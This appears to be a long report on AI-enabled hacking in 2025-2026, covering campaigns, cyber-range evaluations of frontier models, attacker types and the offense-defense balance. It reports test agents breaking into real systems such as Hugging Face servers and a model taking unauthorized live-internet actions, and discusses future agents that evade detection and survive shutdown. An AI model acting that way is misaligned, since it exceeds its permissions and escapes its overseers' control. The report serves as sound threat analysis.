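| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic | Total unknown | At least 17 organizations possibly affected |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 organizations | A small number |
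| Storm-0940, 2026 | Microsoft | More than 2,250 cloud tenants in the ConnectWise attack | "Many organizations" across the wider campaign |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 200 organizations | Nine confirmed |
| Exploit_agent, 2026 | Google | French websites | No count |

CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine organizations, and The Hacker News says the attackers got far enough to plant malware there. KIberblick reports that at twelve or more others, the agents had been guessing passwords and scanning for login details. Nine out of 200 is less than 5%, but that is a minimum, because CrowdStrike could confirm only what it could see. Even nine may be a very good result for a spy agency if they include foreign ministries and the attempts on the others took little effort.

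*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) appeared under a headline saying that Vapor Panda had compromised 140 targets in eleven days. That count may include targets where activity inside the organization was not confirmed, so nine is the safer number to use.

The FBI's November 13 alert on ConnectWise states that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, while Microsoft had reported attempts to sign in to them. *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert published six days later by the local news site JC Post, has "attempted sign-ins" in the same sentence. The FBI may have corrected the text in between. Anyone who relied on the earlier wording would have mistaken these attempts for successful break-ins.

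### Who gets caught, and who does the reporting

These reports overrepresent attackers who are easy to catch. The frameworks send a lot of traffic in a short time, which makes them easy to detect, as both the FBI and the NCSC point out. The FBI also recognizes ARTEX partly by traces the tool leaves by default. Some of the best evidence exists only because attackers made mistakes, such as Vapor Panda's open server or the agents that sent their working memory to Amazon's decoys. A group that uses agents slowly, or only for part of the job, would be much less likely to show up in these reports. The NCSC expects that later frameworks may be quieter.

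This probably means the public record misses many attacks. It also means the record makes attacks with agents look faster and clumsier than they are, since investigators look for speed and noise.

Investigators can also wrongly attribute attacks to AI. They often infer that an attacker used an agent from how quickly the intruder reacts to a failed request or tries a newly found password. Ordinary scripts can be fast too, and after months of headlines about ARTEX, an investigator may be more willing to blame AI for an attack that would have seemed routine in 2024. The evidence is much better when someone recovers the agents' transcripts, as CrowdStrike did, or has the requests themselves, as Anthropic did.

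Nearly all the companies reporting these attacks also sell products that the reports could help promote. Google's announcement of "the era of autonomous attacks" also promoted its product for finding and fixing flaws with AI. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection against the intrusions they describe. Anthropic admits in its reports that criminals and spies misused its model, but the reports also advertise how capable the model is. This doesn't make the findings false, and the companies do have the data, but outsiders can rarely check it. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda nor the main news story about it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

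Many articles can also rest on very few investigations. Most public accounts of the Vapor Panda campaign go back to one CrowdStrike blog post. Axios's *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026) usefully collects several of the company reports but does not independently confirm them. Even the FBI's alert appears to rely on Microsoft, since it gives the same footnote for the ConnectWise figure and for intrusions that took under three hours.

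The strongest evidence that the rise is real comes from CISA, the NCSC and their Swiss, Italian and Canadian counterparts. These agencies dealt with victims in their own countries, have no product to sell, and reported much the same pattern within about a week of each other, so it is very unlikely that all of them are wrong about the direction. Canadian officials, for instance, described incidents they had handled in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The size of the rise is unclear because none of the agencies has published a count of confirmed break-ins in which agents did a substantial part of the work.

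### Old techniques at a new speed

The NCSC agrees with CISA that the agents mostly do familiar things. It wrote that none of the weaknesses attackers are exploiting with them is new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's view that the tools provide "no new capability" that a typical attacker would lack. The same post also describes "an uplift in capability", which the agency attributes to agents working faster, searching more thoroughly, learning at once from failures and costing little. A forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

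The FBI describes at least one intrusion in which ordinary security software stopped the agents from moving on to the servers that control an organization's accounts. That fits what the officials said, since a defense built against human intruders also worked against agents.

The zero-days are the main evidence against it. If Amazon is right about the Asian universities and Google about the criminal it identified in May, agents have sometimes helped attackers find or exploit flaws that had no patch. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show how often the attackers used AI. Human researchers find zero-days too, and some of the increase could come from defenders getting better at noticing them.

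Much of what AI produces for attackers doesn't work. On October 21, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two vulnerabilities. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most of them failed and that AI had probably written them. They could still waste defenders' time, but counting them as attacks would greatly overstate the threat.

### The Binance theft

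In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). It's hard to say what AI contributed, so the theft isn't a clear example of AI hacking.

Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Very little of this resembles the ARTEX campaigns, in which agents tried many targets quickly and moved on. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the tool belonged to Binance. In that article, the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

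The theft therefore counts as an "AI attack" if the term covers any attack in which an AI system played a part, but it may not if the attackers had to bring their own agent. The choice of definition could largely determine any estimate of the money lost to AI-enabled crime, because one $6.3 billion theft would outweigh a great many smaller ones.

A stricter test is uplift, meaning whether AI let the thieves steal money they couldn't have stolen without it. If the hijacked tool gave them access they couldn't have got otherwise, it contributed a lot, even though it was on the victim's side. But a state group with months to spare might have found another way in. Segal is probably right that the other steps needed no AI, but the thieves may still have used it. People ran fake job interviews long before chatbots, and if a model had helped write the questions, Binance would probably have no way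 of knowing.

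## Which attackers gain most?

An AI agent helps an attacker most when it supplies something the attacker lacks, such as skill for a novice or experts' time for an intelligence service. The gain also depends on what agents can do and what other obstacles the attacker faces.

### What agents can do in tests

The best public tests come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that examines advanced AI models, often before their release. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to attack without human help. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, became the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten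 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the range in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten, and also solved "Cooling Tower", a range built around the systems that run industrial equipment, in three of ten.

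Nobody was defending these networks. The models started with access to them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The designers had deliberately included a weak route in each earlier range for the models to find. Zero Energy has no such route and follows many standard defensive practices. On December 1, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

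| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

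*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than three hours' pay for an average American penetration tester. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five-hour run in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and cost about $50.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but still no security team to notice the intruder and respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the test's other limits. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so the test mainly covers what happens after an intruder has a foothold. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards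 against hacking, which an ordinary customer can't do.

OpenAI puts both Astra models in "Critical", its top risk category for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, is more reserved. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The institute and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". The length of the runs could also matter, since a test that stopped after a day would have missed most of GPT-6 Astra's successes on Zero Energy.

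Irregular also measured how well the models avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 52%, while the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. One company's test of two models is too little evidence to establish a trend. But if agents are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, attackers who don't mind being noticed will benefit first.

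### What attackers can actually get

Attackers can't normally use the strongest models without safeguards, but they can download open-weight models. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best hosted models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched models four months older on short tasks and a model almost seven months older on The Last Ones.

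If open-weight models keep trailing by the same gap, one as capable as Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026, and one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra is due between March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute warned against assuming the gap will hold, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open-weight developers may take longer to match.

Open-weight models are also cheap. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times. Because many attacks need to work only once, the extra attempts could help the attacker, although the DeepSeek model is much weaker and might fail every time.

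The campaigns of autumn 2026 suggest that attackers don't need the best model. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest model at its release. Yet Vapor Panda broke into foreign ministries with agents that ran mostly on DeepSeek. Human operators directed those agents, and real ministries have old services and forgotten passwords that a simulation may lack. So a model's failure on a range is weak evidence that real organizations are safe from it.

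Some agents have also broken into real systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face while trying to complete a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that an unreleased OpenAI research model did most of the work. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems. Meta reported a similar case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another at the institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the Claude incidents, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards.

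These incidents show that agents can break into some live production systems as well as simulated ones, even when nobody has chosen those systems as targets. They don't show how well an agent would do against a security team that was expecting an attack.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Tests on cyber ranges leave out the attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It recorded which techniques each account holder had asked Claude for and gave each account holder a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed.

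The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also saw that people with low or middling skill mostly wanted help with preparation early on, such as writing malware, and that more of them later used the model during live intrusions.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, its correlation with the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27. The best marker of high risk was whether an attacker had used Claude to move from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The 54 attackers who had done that, out of 832, scored 56.4 on average, compared with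 46.8 for the whole group.

The only account holder to score 100 was the espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, well above the median of 16, but several low-risk attackers used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set the group apart. It had built software around Claude Code that linked the stages of an attack.

That reading is plausible, but it rests largely on one group. Orchestration is also hard to separate from skill here, because in 2025 the group had to build the software itself, and an amateur probably couldn't have. The sample is also biased because it contains only people who used Claude, got caught and left enough evidence to classify. It can't include an intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

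Since the study ended, free orchestration frameworks have become available to download. ARTEX, released a few months later, does roughly what the espionage group had to build. If Guru and colleagues are right about what made that group dangerous, these frameworks have removed much of its advantage over less skilled attackers.

### Intelligence services

The leading services gain mostly scale. Surveying a target, planning the attack and developing exploits take up most of a typical operation, and all three used to depend on a few experts. An agent can do much of this work for many targets at once. Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX fits this pattern. A military could also gain speed. Cyberattacks have usually taken months to prepare, which makes them hard to use in an unforeseen crisis.

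Intelligence services have a lot to lose if they are discovered, which still limits what they gain from AI agents. The operation against the software company SolarWinds lasted roughly 9 to 15 months, and it was so valuable because the victims didn't notice. An agent that avoids detection half the time is a bad choice for a job like that. For now, the best services will probably keep agents away from their most valuable targets and use them for work that victims can't see, such as looking for zero-days on the services' own computers or reading stolen documents. The campaigns that security companies report may therefore show only the careless part of what states do with AI.

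Agents may also make attacks easier to deny, because an intruder who uses the same free framework as thousands of other people leaves many of the same traces. Microsoft and CrowdStrike still linked ARTEX campaigns to known groups, so this advantage is modest. Agents don't reduce the fear of retaliation, which has done more than any technical obstacle to keep states from using destructive attacks on each other's power grids.

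Less capable states gain more in proportion, because they gain skill as well as scale. A government without good hackers has usually had to buy spyware or hire contractors, and a seller can refuse, overcharge or leak the customer list. With a downloaded model and a free framework, the government can do some of this work itself. A model can also translate and summarize what the agents steal, which eases the shortage of analysts. The strongest remaining limit is political, because a small state caught hacking a US government department has more to fear than the United States would if it were caught hacking that state.

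North Korea doesn't fit either description well. Its hackers are skilled and stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Because the country is already so heavily sanctioned that further punishment has little effect, it can increase its income by attempting more thefts.

### Criminals and companies that sell hacking

For organized criminals, AI agents mainly change which victims are worth attacking. That depends on the cost per successful break-in, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $168, the median on Zero Energy, and one in a hundred succeeds. Each break-in then costs $16,800. If each attempt instead took a human expert a week at an American penetration tester's wage, a break-in would cost about $240,000 at the same success rate. The extortionist whom Anthropic described in August 2025 sometimes demanded more than $500,000.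 With ransoms of that size, an attacker could cover a cost of $16,800 per break-in even if most victims refused to pay, but covering $240,000 would require nearly half of them to pay in full.

The success rate in that example is a guess, but it is clear enough that agents make smaller targets more attractive. Small firms, schools and clinics that never justified a week of an expert's time may now be worth attacking, because an agent could do the work in an afternoon.

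After breaking in, criminals still have to negotiate with the victim, collect the money and launder it without getting arrested. Agents can draft messages to the victim, but they are much less useful for finding someone who will turn a large amount of traceable cryptocurrency into cash. If break-ins become cheap and laundering doesn't, the profit should go to whoever already has launderers, which favors established gangs over newcomers even when both use the same agents.

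The effect on hackers for hire is more mixed. Agents let one expert take on more clients, but they may also let clients do without the expert. Hackers are most likely to lose cheap jobs, such as getting into a business rival's email. Some clients will keep paying a hacker in another country because that puts distance between them and the crime, while an agent running on their own account would link them to it.

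Spyware companies are in a stronger position. They need zero-days for phones, which are among the best-protected devices most people own, and Irregular's results suggest that hardened targets are still difficult for agents. If agents learn to find such flaws, the companies' costs will fall, but it will also become cheaper for governments to do without them. Unlike anonymous gangs, these companies also have offices and bank accounts, so courts and sanctions can reach them.

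Contractors who hack for governments may be the most worrying sellers. They get state protection with less supervision than a state agency, and some already hack for their own profit too. Members of APT41, a Chinese group that works for the state, have attacked video game companies to make money for themselves. An agent that does a contractor's official work could also do private work, and the government might not find out.

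### Novices and political groups

Lone novices gain the most skill because they start with the least. In principle, an agent can take someone from no break-ins to a few, a larger proportional increase than any other group can achieve. Anthropic's bans also suggest this, since they involved less skilled people moving into live intrusions.

Most novices probably do not get this far. The criminal behind the 600 firewall break-ins got stuck when a plan met resistance, and the NCSC judges that the frameworks give a typical attacker no new capability. A provider's safeguards are also more likely to stop a novice than a more capable attacker. Novices make mistakes that reveal who they are, and they rarely know a money launderer. Many do not want to commit a serious crime.

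Neither the ranges nor the bans directly measure how much agents help novices. The ranges have no human attacker, and the bans show what people asked for but not what they could have done alone. A proper trial would give two groups of beginners the same practice targets, one group with an agent and the other with only a search engine, and compare how far they got. The results would soon be out of date. A beginner in 2024 had to understand a model's advice well enough to follow it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy when given only a goal. With a model like that, access would matter much more than the user's skill.

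Political and terrorist groups have fewer reasons to hold back. They don't need to launder money if they only want to cause damage, and those without territory offer little to retaliate against. Their main limit has been skill. Politically motivated hackers have mostly defaced websites or flooded them with traffic, which takes little skill. Agents could let them delete data across many organizations or attack industrial equipment like that simulated in the Cooling Tower range. Mythos Preview got through that range in only three of ten attempts, with no defenders, so such industrial attacks are less of a danger today than ordinary data theft.

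A terrorist organization that seeks fear and publicity may still prefer bombing to hacking a water company's billing system. It also usually wants credit for its attacks, which makes its members easier to trace. Terrorist groups probably gain the least in number of attacks, but a single success could matter more for them than for any other type of attacker.

### Agents that need no operator

All of these attackers still direct their agents to some extent. A 2026 report examines when that will stop being necessary. It defines "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" as systems that could plan and run an operation against a well-defended network for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, a system must at least match what about ten experienced hackers could do with several months and up to $1 million, which is roughly the level of a major ransomware gang. It would also have to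 obtain its own computing power, coordinate its copies and survive attempts to shut it down.

*AI Hacking Agents for Hire* predicts that states will be the first to use these systems, because building them takes skill and money, and that contractors will follow soon after, then criminals as costs fall. Eventually a mid-level gang might have abilities that once belonged only to the elite hacking unit of the US National Security Agency. Operators might also lose control of a system, which would then become a threat itself.

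As a rough guess, the report puts the arrival of such systems between 2028 and 2030. The calculation uses the time horizon, which is the length of the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The target is a task that takes one working month, about 192 hours, with success half the time. Two starting points lead to the two dates:

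- On software engineering tasks, the best model in December 2025 had a time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings. At seven months each, that is about 34 months, or late 2028.
- On hacking tasks, the best models in mid-2025 had a time horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 7.2 doublings. At eight months each, that is about 57 months, or spring 2030.

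The doubling times already look too long. The AI Security Institute estimated eight months for hacking in November 2025 and had cut that to 4.7 months by February 2026. It also calculated 4.2 months for software tasks from data collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. With these rates and the same starting points, the dates become spring 2028 for hacking and late summer 2027 for software. The substitution is a little rough because the newer rates are for tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time.

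Even the faster growth rates may underestimate progress. The original trend implies a time horizon of about three hours for hacking tasks in April 2026. The institute expected six tasks in its test suite to take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The suite had no task longer than 12 hours, so it could no longer measure the model's limit.

Time horizons don't cover everything such a system would need, however, and the report points out that the date depends on the ability that improves most slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over Zero Energy in less than a day, while nobody was trying to remove it. Surviving for months in a network whose owners are looking for it would be much harder, and Irregular's flat scores for evasion suggest that this ability may take longer to develop. The attack that Google announced in November 2026 ran without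 human help, but it targeted known flaws in unpatched websites. On this evidence, agents will probably have the hacking skill before 2028. It is much harder to predict whether they will be able to hide and support themselves by then.

The report's expected order of adoption, with states ahead of criminals, has held up less well, at least for the simpler agents now in use. States had hardly any head start with ARTEX, because neither group had to build anything. A state that developed a more advanced system in secret could still have it before criminals did, until somebody leaked or stole it.

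### A worked example

Whether novices or states gain more depends on what is counted. For either group, the number of successful intrusions in a year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the share of attempts that succeed.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Successful intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States without agents | 50 | 100 | 30% | 1,500 |
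| States with agents | 50 | 200 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Novices without agents | 10,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Novices with agents | 10,000 | 20 | 1% | 2,000 |

The states in this example were already good at breaking in, so agents only double their attempts. The novices make ten times as many attempts and succeed ten times as often, which multiplies their intrusions by a hundred. Their share of all intrusions rises from about 1% to 40%. Even with agents, novices fail 99 times out of 100, but they add 1,980 intrusions, compared with 1,500 for the states.

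The ranking can reverse when attackers are compared by the damage they add. If an intrusion by a state does $5 million of harm and one by a novice does $50,000, the states add $7.5 billion of damage and the novices add $99 million, or just over 1% of the total increase. With these numbers of intrusions, the states add more damage if each of their intrusions does at least about a third more harm than a novice's.

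Averages like these hide how much the damage varies between attacks. The novices' 2,000 intrusions do $100 million of damage in total, and one theft the size of Binance's would be 63 times as much. The harm from espionage is also very hard to put in dollars, because a stolen negotiating position may be worth nothing or may decide a treaty. That makes the $5 million the least reliable number in the example.

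The formula also leaves out how attackers affect each other. Many novices would attack the same poorly protected organizations, so 2,000 intrusions could mean far fewer than 2,000 victims. Some of those victims would then fix their systems, which would lower the success rate. But easy tools also attract new attackers. If the number of novices grew from 10,000 to 15,000, they would match the states at 3,000 intrusions a year, even if none of them became more skilled.

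## Do attackers or defenders benefit more?

Attempted break-ins can increase without more of them succeeding, because defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix their own weaknesses. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it uncertain which side AI will help more in the offense-defense balance, which compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to defend. They expect the answer to depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

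In 2017 the scholar Rebecca Slayton argued that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what each side pays to build and manage a capable organization, and is not a fixed property of computer networks. Some organizations pay much more than others. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply this argument to AI. They think well-funded defenders may gain while organizations and countries that are already behind fall further back.

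### The case for attackers

*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) starts from the old argument that defenders have to guard every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. It adds that defenders also have to keep their systems usable, running and within the law. The paper predicts that attackers will keep their advantage even as defensive models improve, because the number of possible attacks keeps growing.

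The argument is stronger because agents can attack many organizations at little cost. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each organization, its chance of breaking into at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* concludes that agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers.

But after breaking in, the intruder still has to look around, take over accounts and copy the data, and the defender may need to notice only one of these steps. If there are ten steps and each carries a 10% chance of discovery, the defender catches the intruder about 65% of the time. Both sets of figures are invented, and the calculations assume that every attempt and step is independent. In practice, an agent that fails against one well-run network will probably fail against similar ones for the same reason,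 and an organization where nobody checks the alarms could miss all ten steps.

A mistake usually does more harm to a defender than to an attacker. A failed exploit may waste a few dollars, while a bad patch can take a hospital's records offline. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI security tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors because there is no standard way to check their quality, and that attackers don't face this obstacle. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, a model can write a plausible but false vulnerability report in seconds that an expert may spend hours or days reviewing. The paper also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws inside patches that look helpful. Those attacks cost about a thousandth as much as the defense against them, and automated defenses caught only around 62%.

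Even a correct patch protects nobody until people install it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that attackers with similar tools will find many of the same flaws as defenders and use them before patches reach users. Some software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI, which suggests that separate searches find the same flaws. Rescorla judges that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

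The delay is worst at what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls trailing-edge organizations, which have little money and run old systems. They face stronger attackers but can't easily adopt AI defenses. But they do get some protection without paying for it. A small firm that uses a hosted email service, for example, benefits from the provider's fixes without installing anything. Those fixes don't protect a factory controller or hospital scanner whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago.

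### The case for defenders

Defenders own the code and the network, so they can inspect what an outsider has to guess. In a two-week exercise, AI Security Institute staff used frontier models to search a staging version of the institute's own research platform for unsafe settings, and they found and fixed several real problems. A software maker can also search a program before releasing it, when no customer is at risk, and a single patch can protect every customer who installs it.

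Defenders have sometimes prevented an attack even when attackers found the flaw first. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and the patch came out before they could use it.

The most optimistic argument comes from Holley of Mozilla, which reported that Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Holley argues that a program has a finite number of defects, so AI will eventually let defenders remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen one day but replies that Mozilla's experience is a poor guide to the near future, because Mozilla had early access to Mythos, while most software makers will be searching for vulnerabilities at the same time as attackers.

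Holley's argument also depends on how fast developers add new flaws, because defenders benefit more only if they remove flaws faster than they and their AI tools create them. A program that never changed would eventually run out of flaws, but developers keep changing browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that people with little coding experience are now using AI to produce software that companies then rely on.

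Defenders could also replace weak code altogether. Some programming languages, such as Rust, prevent certain memory errors that attackers have exploited for decades. Moving old programs to these languages used to be too expensive, but Rescorla reports that Anthropic's Fable model helped port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust in less than two weeks. Engineers can't carefully review that much new code so quickly, so they may be replacing well-understood flaws with unknown ones. It is therefore unclear how much these rewrites improve security.

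Defenders may also get the best models first, though the head start can be short. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July 2026, three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did so. Kimi K3 was still much weaker at writing exploits. In a test on 41 recent browser-engine flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

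### An example of exposure

The argument about patches becomes clearer with a simple formula. An organization is exposed to a flaw from the day attackers can use it until the day the organization installs the patch:

Days exposed = days until the patch is installed − days until attackers can use the flaw, and never below zero.

In this invented example, AI cuts the time attackers need from 30 days to 1.

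| Days the organization takes to patch | Days exposed when attackers need 30 days | Days exposed when attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 90 | 60 | 89 |

If attackers need 1 day to exploit a vulnerability instead of 30, an organization that patches in 7 days goes from 0 exposed days to 6. It can eliminate that exposure by patching in 1 day. An organization that patches in 90 days goes from 60 exposed days to 89.

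The slow organization gains more exposed days, but it was already exposed before attackers sped up. If it patched in 30 days, it would have 29 exposed days even against the faster attackers, which is fewer than it had before they sped up. The faster organization loses a safety margin it may not have known it had. A security team that has met a seven-day target for years could reasonably believe it is doing well, but its organization would become vulnerable even though the team changed nothing.

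Exposure also depends on the number of flaws. Suppose the slow organization's software has 20 newly disclosed flaws a year, and each leaves it exposed for 89 days. That is 1,780 days of exposure, counting overlapping days separately. If defenders use AI to find and disclose twice as many flaws, the total rises to 3,560 days. For an organization that patches in 1 day, the total stays at zero. The same defensive research can therefore help organizations that patch quickly and increase the exposure of those that don't.

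The formula leaves out how likely an attack is on any given day, and many break-ins don't involve an unpatched flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Another 11% began with phone calls that tricked employees, which no patch would have prevented.

### How soon attacks begin

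Google's figures suggest that the average time from a patch's release to exploitation is now negative, meaning that exploitation begins before the patch is available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. With −7 in the formula, an organization that installed the patch a day after its release would have been exposed for 8 days, including 7 before the patch was available.

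*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a different dataset of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with exploits. The median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 days in 2021, about five in 2023, and zero in 2025. The share with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

Both sets of figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 but still only 0.8% of the serious vulnerabilities disclosed. An organization that knew which 0.8% to patch first would have a much easier job than the averages suggest, but a shorter delay before attacks begin leaves it less time to identify them.

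Some of the apparent speed-up in exploitation may come from how researchers count. If they group flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw from 2018 has had years for a late exploit to appear, while one from 2025 has had only months, so a 771-day delay couldn't show up yet. Researchers can avoid this by tracking every flaw for the same length of time, as Mosk (2026) does in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

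Mosk also shows how much the delay varies by vendor. Among exploited flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was zero days for a group of 13 large American organizations, such as Microsoft and Cisco, and 175 days for Chinese firms. Fewer investigators may be watching Chinese routers and cameras, so the first evidence may appear long after the first attack.

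AI agents can't have caused most of the decline in these figures. The median in the dataset that Mayoral-Vilches cites had already fallen 703 days by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organizational failures. Many defenders already had little time to respond when capable agents spread in 2026.

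### Agents on both sides

Tests of agents that find and repair flaws favor defenders, at least when nobody is attacking. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, had automated systems find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the finalists found 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted, along with 18 real zero-days, in 54 million lines of code. The average cost was about $152 per task.

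Later research suggests the same. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites BountyBench, a benchmark on which frontier agents were notably better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, finds that agents can now discover, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. Models available only to selected partners now patch at an expert level, while public models are less skilled but still capable.

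*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that defense is harder against an opponent, based on 23 matches on Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent got only an internet address.

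| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept all services running and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

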